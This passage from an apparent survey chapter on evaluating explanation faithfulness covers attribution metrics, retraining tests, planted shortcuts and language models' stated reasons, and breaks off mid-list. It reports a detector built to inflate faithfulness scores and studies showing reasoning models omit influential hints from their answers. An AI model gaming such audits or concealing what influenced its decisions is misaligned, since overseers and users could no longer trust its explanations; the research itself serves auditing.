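Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an attribution only to decide which words to delete. Infidelity, introduced by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also tests the numbers themselves. The tester chooses a set of changes I to the input and treats the attribution φ as a prediction of how much each one will lower the score s:

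infidelity = average over I of [Σ Iⱼφⱼ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

The sum is the predicted drop, and the term in parentheses is the actual drop. A lower infidelity is better. When the changes are deletions, Iⱼ is 1 for a deleted word and 0 for the others, so the predicted drop is the sum of the deleted words' importance numbers. For the original toy classifier, the words' contributions exactly predict the drop from every deletion, so their infidelity is 0.

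No attribution can achieve that for "Great, broken again" in the version with the extra feature. Deleting "great" lowers the score by 1.0, deleting "broken" lowers it by 5.2, and deleting both lowers it by 2.2. If these three changes count equally, the results are:

| Attribution for "great" and "broken" | Predicted drops | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of single deletions: +1.0, +5.2 | 1.0, 5.2, 6.2 | 5.33 |
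| Shapley values: −1.0, +3.2 | −1.0, 3.2, 2.2 | 2.67 |
| Lowest possible infidelity: −0.33, +3.87 | −0.33, 3.87, 3.53 | 1.78 |

If the tester deletes only one word at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 4. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that when the changes delete single features, the attribution with the lowest infidelity consists of the effects of those deletions. They also prove that it approaches the gradient for very small changes to single features and equals the Shapley values for a particular weighting of larger deletions. The tester's choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

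Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the tester deletes many random sets of words, all of the same size, and calculates

correlation between s(x) − s(x without S) and Σ φⱼ over the words j in S

The correlation tests whether sets of words with higher total importance also cause larger drops in the score when deleted. Multiplying every importance number by ten would make the infidelity much worse but leave the correlation unchanged. A high correlation can also hide a value with the wrong sign. Deleting the three words of "Great, broken again" one at a time lowers the score by 1.0, 5.2 and 0, while their Shapley values are −1.0, 3.2 and 0. The correlation is 0.92, even though the value for "great" implies that deleting it would raise the score. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know which words are most important, but it would matter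 to one who plans to edit the message.

### Stability under small changes

Another test compares explanations of nearly identical inputs. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation Φ when the input moves by at most a distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A related measure divides each change in the explanation by the distance moved and takes the largest of these local rates. In practice, researchers estimate max-sensitivity by sampling points near x. For text, those points are usually slightly shifted embedding vectors, so the embedding gap affects this test too.

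An explanation is suspect if it changes a lot while the classifier's output hardly changes. But stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. A program that gives the same importance numbers for every document has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value, whatever the classifier does. The classifier may also switch from one reason to another between two similar inputs, and a faithful explanation then has to change too.

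Yeh and colleagues therefore use the measure together with infidelity. They show that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs can lower both. With too much averaging, the explanation approaches the constant one.

### Words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases

When a classifier compares two texts, a list of important words may not show which word in one text matters to which word in the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares explanations that list single words with ones that list pairs of words or pairs of phrases. In a fact-checking example, a pair of phrases links "the most populous county in the USA" in one text to "Los Angeles County" in the other. The comparison first appeared in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024).

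The classifiers were BERT and BART, a related model that can also generate text. Sun trained each on SNLI, the collection that e-SNLI extends, and on FEVER, where the model decides whether evidence supports a claim. Each type of explanation came in three versions, based on Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. With two models and two datasets, that makes 12 comparisons of the three types.

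Three pairs of phrases contain many more words than three single words, so they would have an unfair advantage. For each text, Sun counted the distinct words in the phrases and selected words for the other types until they reached the same number. Each type also had a baseline of random words, word pairs or phrase pairs. The study counted how often masking the selected words, or all the others, changed the label, rather than measuring drops in probability.

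On comprehensiveness, single words came first in seven of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other five. According to Sun, phrase pairs never came first because phrases include words that make them readable but don't affect the prediction. When the number of words is fixed, each of these takes the place of a word that might matter. On sufficiency, phrase pairs came first in seven comparisons and single words in three, perhaps because a phrase keeps its meaning better than scattered words when everything else is masked.

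Single words beat the random baselines on both measures in every comparison. Phrase pairs always beat them on comprehensiveness but often had trouble doing so on sufficiency for FEVER, where the texts are longer. Word pairs based on integrated gradients were mostly worse than random on comprehensiveness. In these tests, single words are the safer choice for finding words that influence the classifier, even though phrase pairs won more of the comparisons on sufficiency.

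Agreement with human annotators gave nearly the opposite result. On FEVER, single-word explanations of BERT scored between 56.9% and 61.1%, while random words scored 63.1%. Single-word explanations of BART also scored worse than random. A team that chose its explanation method by human agreement alone would therefore have rejected these explanations, even though they beat chance on both faithfulness measures.

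### Measuring faithfulness before and after debiasing

Changing the classifier may also affect how well its explanations score. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested this in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* with LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. The classifier uses the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights to predict which of ten articles the applicant says the state violated.

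To reduce the influence of stereotypes, they added a penalty during training that pushes apart the vectors of words with opposite meanings on two scales, warmth and competence. They trained the model with and without the penalty from five random seeds. To measure faithfulness, they explained 200 test cases, masked everything except the top 1%, 5% or 10% of word pieces, and recorded the absolute change in probability. These are the average sufficiency scores:

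| Word pieces kept | SHAP, original | SHAP, debiased | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

SHAP's sufficiency got worse in all five runs at all three lengths. Comprehensiveness hardly changed, and the small difference in accuracy was within the variation between runs. The penalty did not make the model fairer either, since the gap in positive predictions between cases that mention ethnic minorities and other cases was 0.119 before and 0.117 after. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that a change in explanation scores does not show whether a model has become fairer, so auditors have to measure fairness directly.

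A control experiment shows that the effect depended little on stereotypes. When El Kacemi and colleagues paired the same words at random and forced the vectors in each pair apart, sufficiency at 5% worsened by almost as much, from 0.123 to 0.162.

It is less clear that the explanations became less faithful. The study compares raw scores from different models, and Edin and colleagues showed that such comparisons can mislead. If the penalty made the classifier spread its reliance over more words, even perfectly accurate attributions would get a worse sufficiency score. The SHAP values were also rough estimates, because the program used only 128 altered copies of each case to score up to 512 word pieces.

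The effect of length is also odd. If the added word pieces supported the prediction, keeping ten times as many should have brought the output closer to the output for the full text. It made almost no difference for the original model, and it moved the debiased model's output further away. The study records only the size of each change, not whether the probability rose or fell. At least 90% of each text was masked, so the scores may partly reflect how the two models respond to nearly blank documents. Comparing the top word pieces with random ones in each model would help separate that response from the quality of the explanations.

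## Why faithfulness measures disagree, and how they are tested

Suppose a document has four words, A, B, C and D. A classifier gives the class a probability of 0.95 if A and B are both present or C and D are both present, and 0.05 otherwise. The full document gets 0.95. Two possible rationales score as follows:

| Rationale | Probability with only these words | Probability without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
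|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

{A, B} is a perfect rationale by sufficiency and useless by comprehensiveness, while the reverse is true of {A, C}. Both scores are correct. A and B are enough to produce the label, but deleting them doesn't change it, because C and D would produce it too. Deleting A and C changes the label because it breaks both pairs, but A and C alone would not produce it. If words may only be removed, {A, B} is a provably sufficient set and {A, C} is a minimal removal set.

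Infidelity gives a third answer if the tester deletes one word at a time. No single deletion changes the probability, so attributing zero to every word predicts each result exactly and has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values, 0.225 for each word, have an infidelity of about 0.05.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a classifier with four features and three attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each attribution's top two features serve as the rationale. With the scores rescaled to probabilities, the results are:

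| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution is best on one measure. Adding a feature never lowers this classifier's score, so the rankings can reverse even when no feature counts against the class. The features must interact, though, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency always agree on the toy complaint classifier, whose features do not interact.

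Faithfulness measures also disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues break a measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgments. In symbols,

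faithfulness = 𝒜 [ ℓ(s(x), s(x′)) ]

where s is the classifier's score, x′ ranges over the altered inputs, ℓ judges each response and 𝒜 combines the results. The explanation determines the altered inputs, the judgment or both. Four familiar measures make these choices:

| Measure | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | The score falls | None, as there is only one result |
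| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | None, as there is only one result |
| Infidelity | The text after each of a chosen set of changes | The drop matches the predicted drop | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The text without random sets of words of one size | Larger drops go with larger predicted drops | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They conclude that the measures differ because an explanation doesn't specify what it means. A reader can take a rationale to mean that the label depends on these words or that these words are enough for the label. A reader can also take an attribution as a prediction of what each change would do, or just as a ranking.

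The measures disagree in the four-word example even though every probability is exact, so the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities, not from errors in measuring the same one. Someone choosing a measure therefore has to consider what people will use the explanation for.

The framework covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to these measures. The framework therefore cannot show that everyone who asks for faithfulness accepts the model's behavior as the standard. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process instead.

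### What a credit-denial notice should list

The same paper's case study shows how far a specific use can settle these choices. It covers the notices in which American lenders give their principal reasons for turning down an applicant. The official interpretation of the rule on these notices requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored," but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

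Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in the notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to assign each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies two of that measure's design choices.

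One choice is the reference profile with which the applicant is compared. The notice is meant to explain why the lender did not approve the application and to help the applicant see what to improve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a profile close to the approval threshold suits both purposes better. The procedure allows this, but the bank's illustration uses a profile at the favorable 75th percentile on every predictor. With a reference that strong, a factor can rank high even if the applicant does as well on it as people who barely qualified. One of the official example methods supports their view because it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants, so the law allows a near-threshold profile but does not require one.

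The other choice is how to treat factors that interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4 only when they occur together. Past delinquency raises the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
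|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the utilization figure in the applicant's file was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column would fail in a different case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues find no rule in the law or its purposes that decides between the two rankings, and they leave the choices of judgment and combination to future work. How the notice is used therefore narrows the choice of reference but does not single out one measure.

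### Text that nobody would write

Even with the right comparison, the classifier's response may be uninformative. Deleting "refund" and "broken" from the message about the kettle leaves "The kettle came late and. I want a, thanks." A neural classifier was trained on few such messages, so if its probability falls, the cause may be the missing words or the odd text that remains.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be for images. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant color. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

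Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual statement of the problem is too weak. For a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the probability to fall, but they object that the model never learned in training how to respond to the removal. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces each word with a mask, a special token that stands for a hidden word. Every comparison uses the model's output for a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data. That output, and therefore the explanation's score, depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's settings, while people who read the score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

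### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain," which makes the altered inputs familiar:

1. Rank the features of every training and test example with the explanation method under test.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked features, such as 10%, 50% or 90%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training set and measure their accuracy on the altered test set.
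4. Compare this accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same share of features at random.

Removing the features that a good explanation method ranks as most important should lower accuracy more than removing random features does. In one set of image experiments, raw gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random removal.

Redundant words can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Suppose "refund" and "want" always occur together, and the original classifier uses only "refund." An explanation that names "refund" is correct, but after "refund" is removed, the retrained classifier learns to use "want" and stays just as accurate. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore recomputes the explanation after each round of removal and retraining. The second explanation would name "want," and accuracy would fall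 once that word was removed too.

The summary score is the area between the accuracy curves for random and targeted removal, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of zero or less means that targeted removal did no better than random removal. The scores below are for film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (SNLI) and artificial stories with questions (bAbI-3).

| Data | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
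|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients did better than the other method on film reviews but worse on the stories. For sentence pairs, which method did better depended on the model. A team therefore cannot choose a method based on results for another task or model.

Removal can also leak the correct label. If the method removes "bad" from negative reviews because the word supports that label, any remaining "bad" is a sign of a positive review, and the new model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is.

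A more basic limitation is that ROAR tests newly trained models, which share the architecture of the model someone wants explained but not its weights. Separately trained classifiers can give the same labels for different reasons, so the result only describes how an explanation method performs on an architecture and a dataset. An applicant or engineer who wants to check the explanation of a single decision needs a different test.

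### Training the classifier on masked text

Another remedy is to train the classifier on altered text. Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training example with most of its words removed. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on texts with words removed improved by up to 22.9 points.

The preparation changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues used a random search, with about 1,000 runs of the classifier, to find the word set with the highest comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about passages, the highest score found was 55.8 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for prepared ones. They attribute the ordinary classifiers' higher score to extreme reactions to unfamiliar text, which make high-scoring word sets easier to find, rather than to better explanations.

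Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, go further by training RoBERTa to handle any amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in each text in the other half. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text. When every word was masked, a RoBERTa classifier without this training did worse than always choosing the most common class, while those with it did about as well as that or better.

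A statistical test also checks whether the masked texts are familiar to the model by comparing its internal vectors for each masked text with those for masked validation texts. Ordinary classifiers often failed the test, and the prepared ones almost always passed. The test can only find evidence that a text is unfamiliar, so passing does not prove that the text is familiar.

On short film reviews, ranking words by the effect of deleting each one alone gave an area of 51.6 between the random and targeted masking curves. Integrated gradients scored 31.8, gradient length 12.2, and gradient times input −3.7. Methods that mask words may have an advantage because the measure masks words too.

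Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the classifier that people will use. But the developer has to train the classifier this way from the start, so one already in service would have to be replaced. The approach also relies on a mask token, which BERT and RoBERTa have but GPT-type models usually lack.

### Replacing words with likely alternatives

A tester could instead keep the text natural by filling the gaps with likely words from a language model, then averaging the classifier's predictions over many versions. Hase and colleagues compared this with four simpler ways of removing words at random, using the drop in accuracy as a sign of how strange the altered texts were to an ordinary classifier. Accuracy fell least when they masked the words or stopped the network from attending to them. With likely replacements, accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method.

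This result could occur even if the replacements read naturally. If "The food was terrible" becomes "The food was excellent," the sentence is natural but its label should change, so accuracy measured against the old label will fall. Unlike deletion, replacement tests what the classifier would do if the customer had written something else that was likely in that place. Because the score depends partly on the language model's predictions, two testers with different language models can get different results for the same explanation.

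### Tests with known answers

To test a method or measure, researchers need cases where they already know what the classifier relied on. One way to create such cases is to plant a shortcut, a simple clue that predicts the label in the training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added two made-up tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts. In one version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token determined it only if a third token was also present. In the hardest version, the label depended on which of the two tokens came first.

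They mixed the altered texts into the original data, making it 20% larger, and trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixture. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with shortcuts, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The classifiers trained on the mixture must therefore have relied on the shortcuts, so a faithful attribution should rank the planted tokens highest.

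Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods failed even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Small details mattered, such as whether the gradient is taken of the probability or of the score before the sigmoid. These details also matter in practice. For one film review, a gradient method ranked the name "eastwood" as the most important word, gradient times input and LIME ranked it last, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle.

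A planted shortcut is much simpler than most real evidence, so a method that finds one may still miss reasons spread over fifty words. A classifier may also behave differently on texts without the planted tokens. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also inserts shortcuts into film reviews. In a review without the inserted shortcut that ended "Rating: 4/10," one method gave "10" an importance of 0.869. This is credible, since Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that sentiment classifiers rely on such ratings. In another review, the top word was "director," with 0.578, and nobody knows whether that reflects a quirk of the classifier or an error by the method.

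*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies the same idea inside a language model. The experimenters insert a sentiment word into a sentence and first check that the measured output moves in the right direction, because no later result about faithfulness can be trusted if it doesn't. They then use the internal features that respond to the insertion as the known answer. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses classifiers that should have learned no connection between the class and any word or position, so the known answer is that no word should receive credit.

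Random explanations provide a simpler check on the measures themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a quantity called diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues introduced. The tester collects pairs of explanations in which u is known to be more faithful than v, and calculates

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the measure scores u as more faithful than v

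Chan and colleagues used random explanations as the unfaithful ones. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, but a high score may show only that the measure can distinguish a reasonable explanation from a random one, which is easier than choosing between two reasonable ones. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* instead creates the pairs by editing the model, and extends the test to explanations in ordinary language.

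Transparent models allow the most complete tests of faithfulness measures, because anyone can read their weights. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on a linear model with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

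The formula that generated their data suggests another interpretation, because all 16 features contain the same random noise. A linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. For example, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the first minus the second is the signal. The second carries no information about the label by itself, but without it the model can't subtract the noise. The drop without retraining was therefore correct evidence about what this model used, while ROAR showed what a new model could learn from the remaining data. Even with a transparent model, the correct answer depends on which of these the tester wants to know.

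### Raising the score without a better explanation

Developers can also search directly for explanations that score well on a measure. Hase and colleagues' random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons by trying many word sets and keeping the one with the best score. This is a sensible way to find explanations if a better score means a better explanation.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that a high faithfulness score need not mean that an explanation is faithful. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They put a second program in front of a BERT classifier to detect whether a text is a full document, a rationale alone or a document with its rationale deleted. Full documents go to the classifier as usual. The program reports a probability of 1 for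 the predicted class when it detects a rationale alone, and 0 when the rationale has been deleted.

On film reviews, the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 92.4 and the explanations of full documents did not change. Comprehensiveness rose as follows:

| Explanation method | Original classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
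| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random words scored higher than any real method did without it, even though the detector identified the kind of text correctly only 85% of the time in that case. Sufficiency improved less, because the original classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the rationale.

The measure remained accurate in a narrow sense, because the combined program does respond to altered documents in this way. But people submit such documents only to test explanations. Masked training stops an honest developer from getting inflated scores by accident, but it would not stop a dishonest one from adding a detector. An outside auditor would therefore need to inspect the program as well as its scores.

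Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a measure designed to catch a different trick. A program that selects rationales could mark a positive review by selecting a period and a negative one by selecting a comma, and a classifier trained with it could then predict the label from the punctuation. EVAL-X gives the rationale to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, which should not have learned this code. Using only the predicted label and a table of word frequencies, Hsia and colleagues selected the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. These words contain no information about how the classifier reached the label, but the separate model recovered the correct label from them for 83.7% of reviews, close enough to the original classifier's 92.5% to pass.

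### Whether faithfulness is definite enough to be a goal

Some researchers have drawn discouraging conclusions from results like these, and Shanklin and colleagues quote two of them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios," and Azzolin and colleagues question whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for networks that process graphs.

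Shanklin and colleagues reply that the general requirement is incomplete but becomes definite once someone specifies the use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance. A faithful attribution must predict the effects of those changes within that tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in this way or explicitly prepared for them.

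The four-word document supports this reply, since "A and B alone are enough for the label" and "deleting A and C changes the label" are both true, and anyone can check each with one run of the classifier. They contradict each other only when a tester calls one rationale more faithful without saying for what purpose. Testers who disagree in this way should state which question they are asking, and can keep faithfulness as a goal.

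Even when the use is stated, more than one measure may be reasonable, as with the credit notices. A lender can then report which measure it chose and why, and a regulator can object. The requirement that training cover the changes is harder to meet, because most classifiers already in service were not trained that way. For those classifiers, a drop in probability after a deletion is a true measure of their response to the edited text, but it may reveal little about how they handle real messages.

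Some uses also require evidence that none of these behavioral measures provides. For example, an engineer repairing a network needs to know which internal components produced an error, and two networks with identical outputs may need different repairs.

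## When a language model states its reasons

Many current classifiers are general-purpose language models. A company sends the model a message and a list of labels, and asks it to choose a label and explain the choice. For the message about the kettle, the model might return "Complaint," followed by "The kettle arrived late and broken." Reasons that a model writes for its own decision are also called self-explanations. They need no attribution method, and any customer can read them.

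### Two outputs from one model

A language model writes one word piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the label y comes before the reason r, the probability of the whole reply to a message x is

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

The second factor has no effect on the label. A programmer could replace it with any other way of writing reasons, even one that always cites late delivery, and every label would stay the same. When the network writes the reason, it can still use the internal vectors it computed while choosing the label, but ordinary training does not check that it does. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on self-explanations, questions whether these reasons reflect genuine introspection, because the model writes them by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about that process.

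If the reason comes first, the formula becomes

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

When a model writes its reason r before its label y, the label can depend on the reason as well as directly on the message x. If P(y | x, r) is the same for every reason the model might write, the reason has no influence on the label. Reasoning models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the answer often contains a shorter explanation. One decision can therefore have two different stated reasons.

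### What a stated reason claims

As a model's stated reason for a label, "The kettle arrived late and broken" implies that the lateness and the damage affected the label. A reader may also assume that nothing else mattered much. If the model wrote the reason before the label, a reader may take it as a step in the computation.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the toy classifier chooses the label and a separate program prints that sentence just before it. The sentence is right about "late" and "broken," but it leaves out "refund," the strongest reason, and the classifier would have reached the same score if the program had printed nothing. Each test below addresses one of these claims. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not apply directly, because a stated reason need not consist of words from the message.

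### Hints that the reason leaves out

To test for omissions, researchers plant an influence they know about:

1. Ask the model for a label.
2. Ask again with a hint toward a different label, such as a remark that a manager has already filed the message as praise.
3. Keep the cases in which the label changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the stated reason mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known. They showed that a chain of thought can rationalize a wrong answer while omitting the factor that biased it, as Patil (2025) recounts in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with reasoning models and found that the models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

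More recent results depend heavily on which text the tester reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports three extreme cases:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the chain of thought | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An auditor who can read the chain of thought would almost always find the hint, but a customer who sees only the answer would almost never learn of it.

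Measured faithfulness also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In the same study, a language model judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7%, while a pipeline that combined text patterns with a different model put it at 82.6%. For sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with the user, the judge's figure was 43 percentage points lower than the pipeline's. *Lie to Me* also concludes that models are less faithful about hints that exert social pressure than about hints that involve breaking rules. This main finding therefore concerns a kind of hint on which the two scoring methods disagree most.

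A planted hint also provides no test if it doesn't change the label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. As models improve, fewer of them are swayed by planted hints, so the test has fewer cases to examine, whether or not the models' stated reasons have become more faithful. The paper quotes Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." A model that reports every planted hint may still leave out other influences on its label.

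### Inserted words and changed concepts

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) used less conspicuous changes. In one test, they insert a word into the input and check whether the label changes. If inserting "slightly" before "late" changes the label from complaint to general feedback, the new reason should mention "slightly" or what it conveys. In another test, they build a new input from the stated reason and check whether the label stays the same. On the toy classifier, "The kettle arrived late and broken" would pass, because those words alone score 1.0. According to Patil, the tests showed that reasons can stay plausible without reflecting the evidence that decided the label.

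A reason that repeats the whole message would always mention the inserted word, so it would pass the insertion test without explaining anything. Later versions of the test therefore compare the size of each word's effect with whether the reason mentions it. If "slightly" changes the probability by 0.40 and "yesterday" changes it by 0.02, a good reason mentions "slightly" and can leave out "yesterday". Repeating the whole message gets no credit, because it mentions every word regardless of its effect.

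These tests assume that the label changed because of the new word's meaning, which is doubtful for models that react to trivial changes of wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower accuracy, although no sensible explanation would mention that phrase. Random insertions can also produce text that nobody would write, which was also a problem with the deletion tests.

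Matton and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts instead of single words. In a simple version of this approach, a tester rewrites many messages so that the goods are no longer damaged, and calculates

effect of a concept = average change in P(y | x) when the concept changes

The tester then compares each concept's effect on the labels with how often the concept appears in the stated reasons. If damage hardly affects the labels but appears in most of the reasons, the reasons are misleading about the model's general behavior, even if no single reason can be proved false.

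Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses combinations. In the four-word document, where either of two pairs of words was enough for the label, changing any one word had no effect. They also tried the method on records of breast cancer patients, and some of the altered records were medically inconsistent.

### Edits to the written reasoning

A tester can check whether the model uses its written steps by changing the steps and leaving the message alone. For example, the tester can cut the chain of thought short or add a mistake to it, then let the model continue to a label. If the label never changes, the model probably didn't need the steps. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran interventions of this kind. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* cites their work and Turpin's as evidence that chains of thought often justify an answer after the fact.

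The results are hard to interpret. Suppose the tester changes the reason to "The customer is pleased that the kettle came early." If the label stays "Complaint", the model may not be using its written reasoning, or it may have compared the new sentence with the message and discounted it as false. If the label changes, the test shows that a false reason can affect the label, but not that the original reason did.

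The problem is worse when the model wrote the reason after the label. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use a test of this type, adapted from Madsen and colleagues (2024). They edit the reason just enough to support another label, then give it to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to the other label, they count the original reason as faithful. But the original reason did not exist when the model first chose the label, so the test can only measure how persuasive the edited one is.

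They compare this test with a score that averages three others:

- whether the reason can answer questions that the model generated from it
- whether the label changes when the model rewrites the reason to support another label
- whether the model recognizes that too little information remains after the words it named as important are gone

The two measures gave different results for about half of the reasons. The cutoff may explain some of this difference. Dhaini and colleagues count only the top quarter of averaged scores as faithful, so if three-quarters of the reasons passed the editing test, the results would differ for at least half of all the reasons, even if both measures ranked them in the same order. Still, a company that used one of these measures to approve explanations would approve quite different ones if it switched to the other.

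### Agreement between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that many of these tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, rather than faithfulness. A test that uses only outputs cannot distinguish two models that produce the same labels and reasons in different ways.

The objection matters little for a claim about behavior, such as "the damage affected the label." A tester can check that claim by removing the damage from the message and seeing whether the label changes, subject to the usual doubts about unnatural text. The objection matters more for a claim about the computation, such as "the model used this step," because the model could produce the same label without using that step.

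The objection is strongest against tests that don't examine the decision. When a model writes questions about its own stated reason and then answers them from that reason, a good score shows only that the reason contains the answers, so the toy program that always gives late delivery as its reason could get a perfect score.

### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues test something more practical: whether a stated reason helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. The procedure is as follows:

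1. The model under test labels a case and explains the label.
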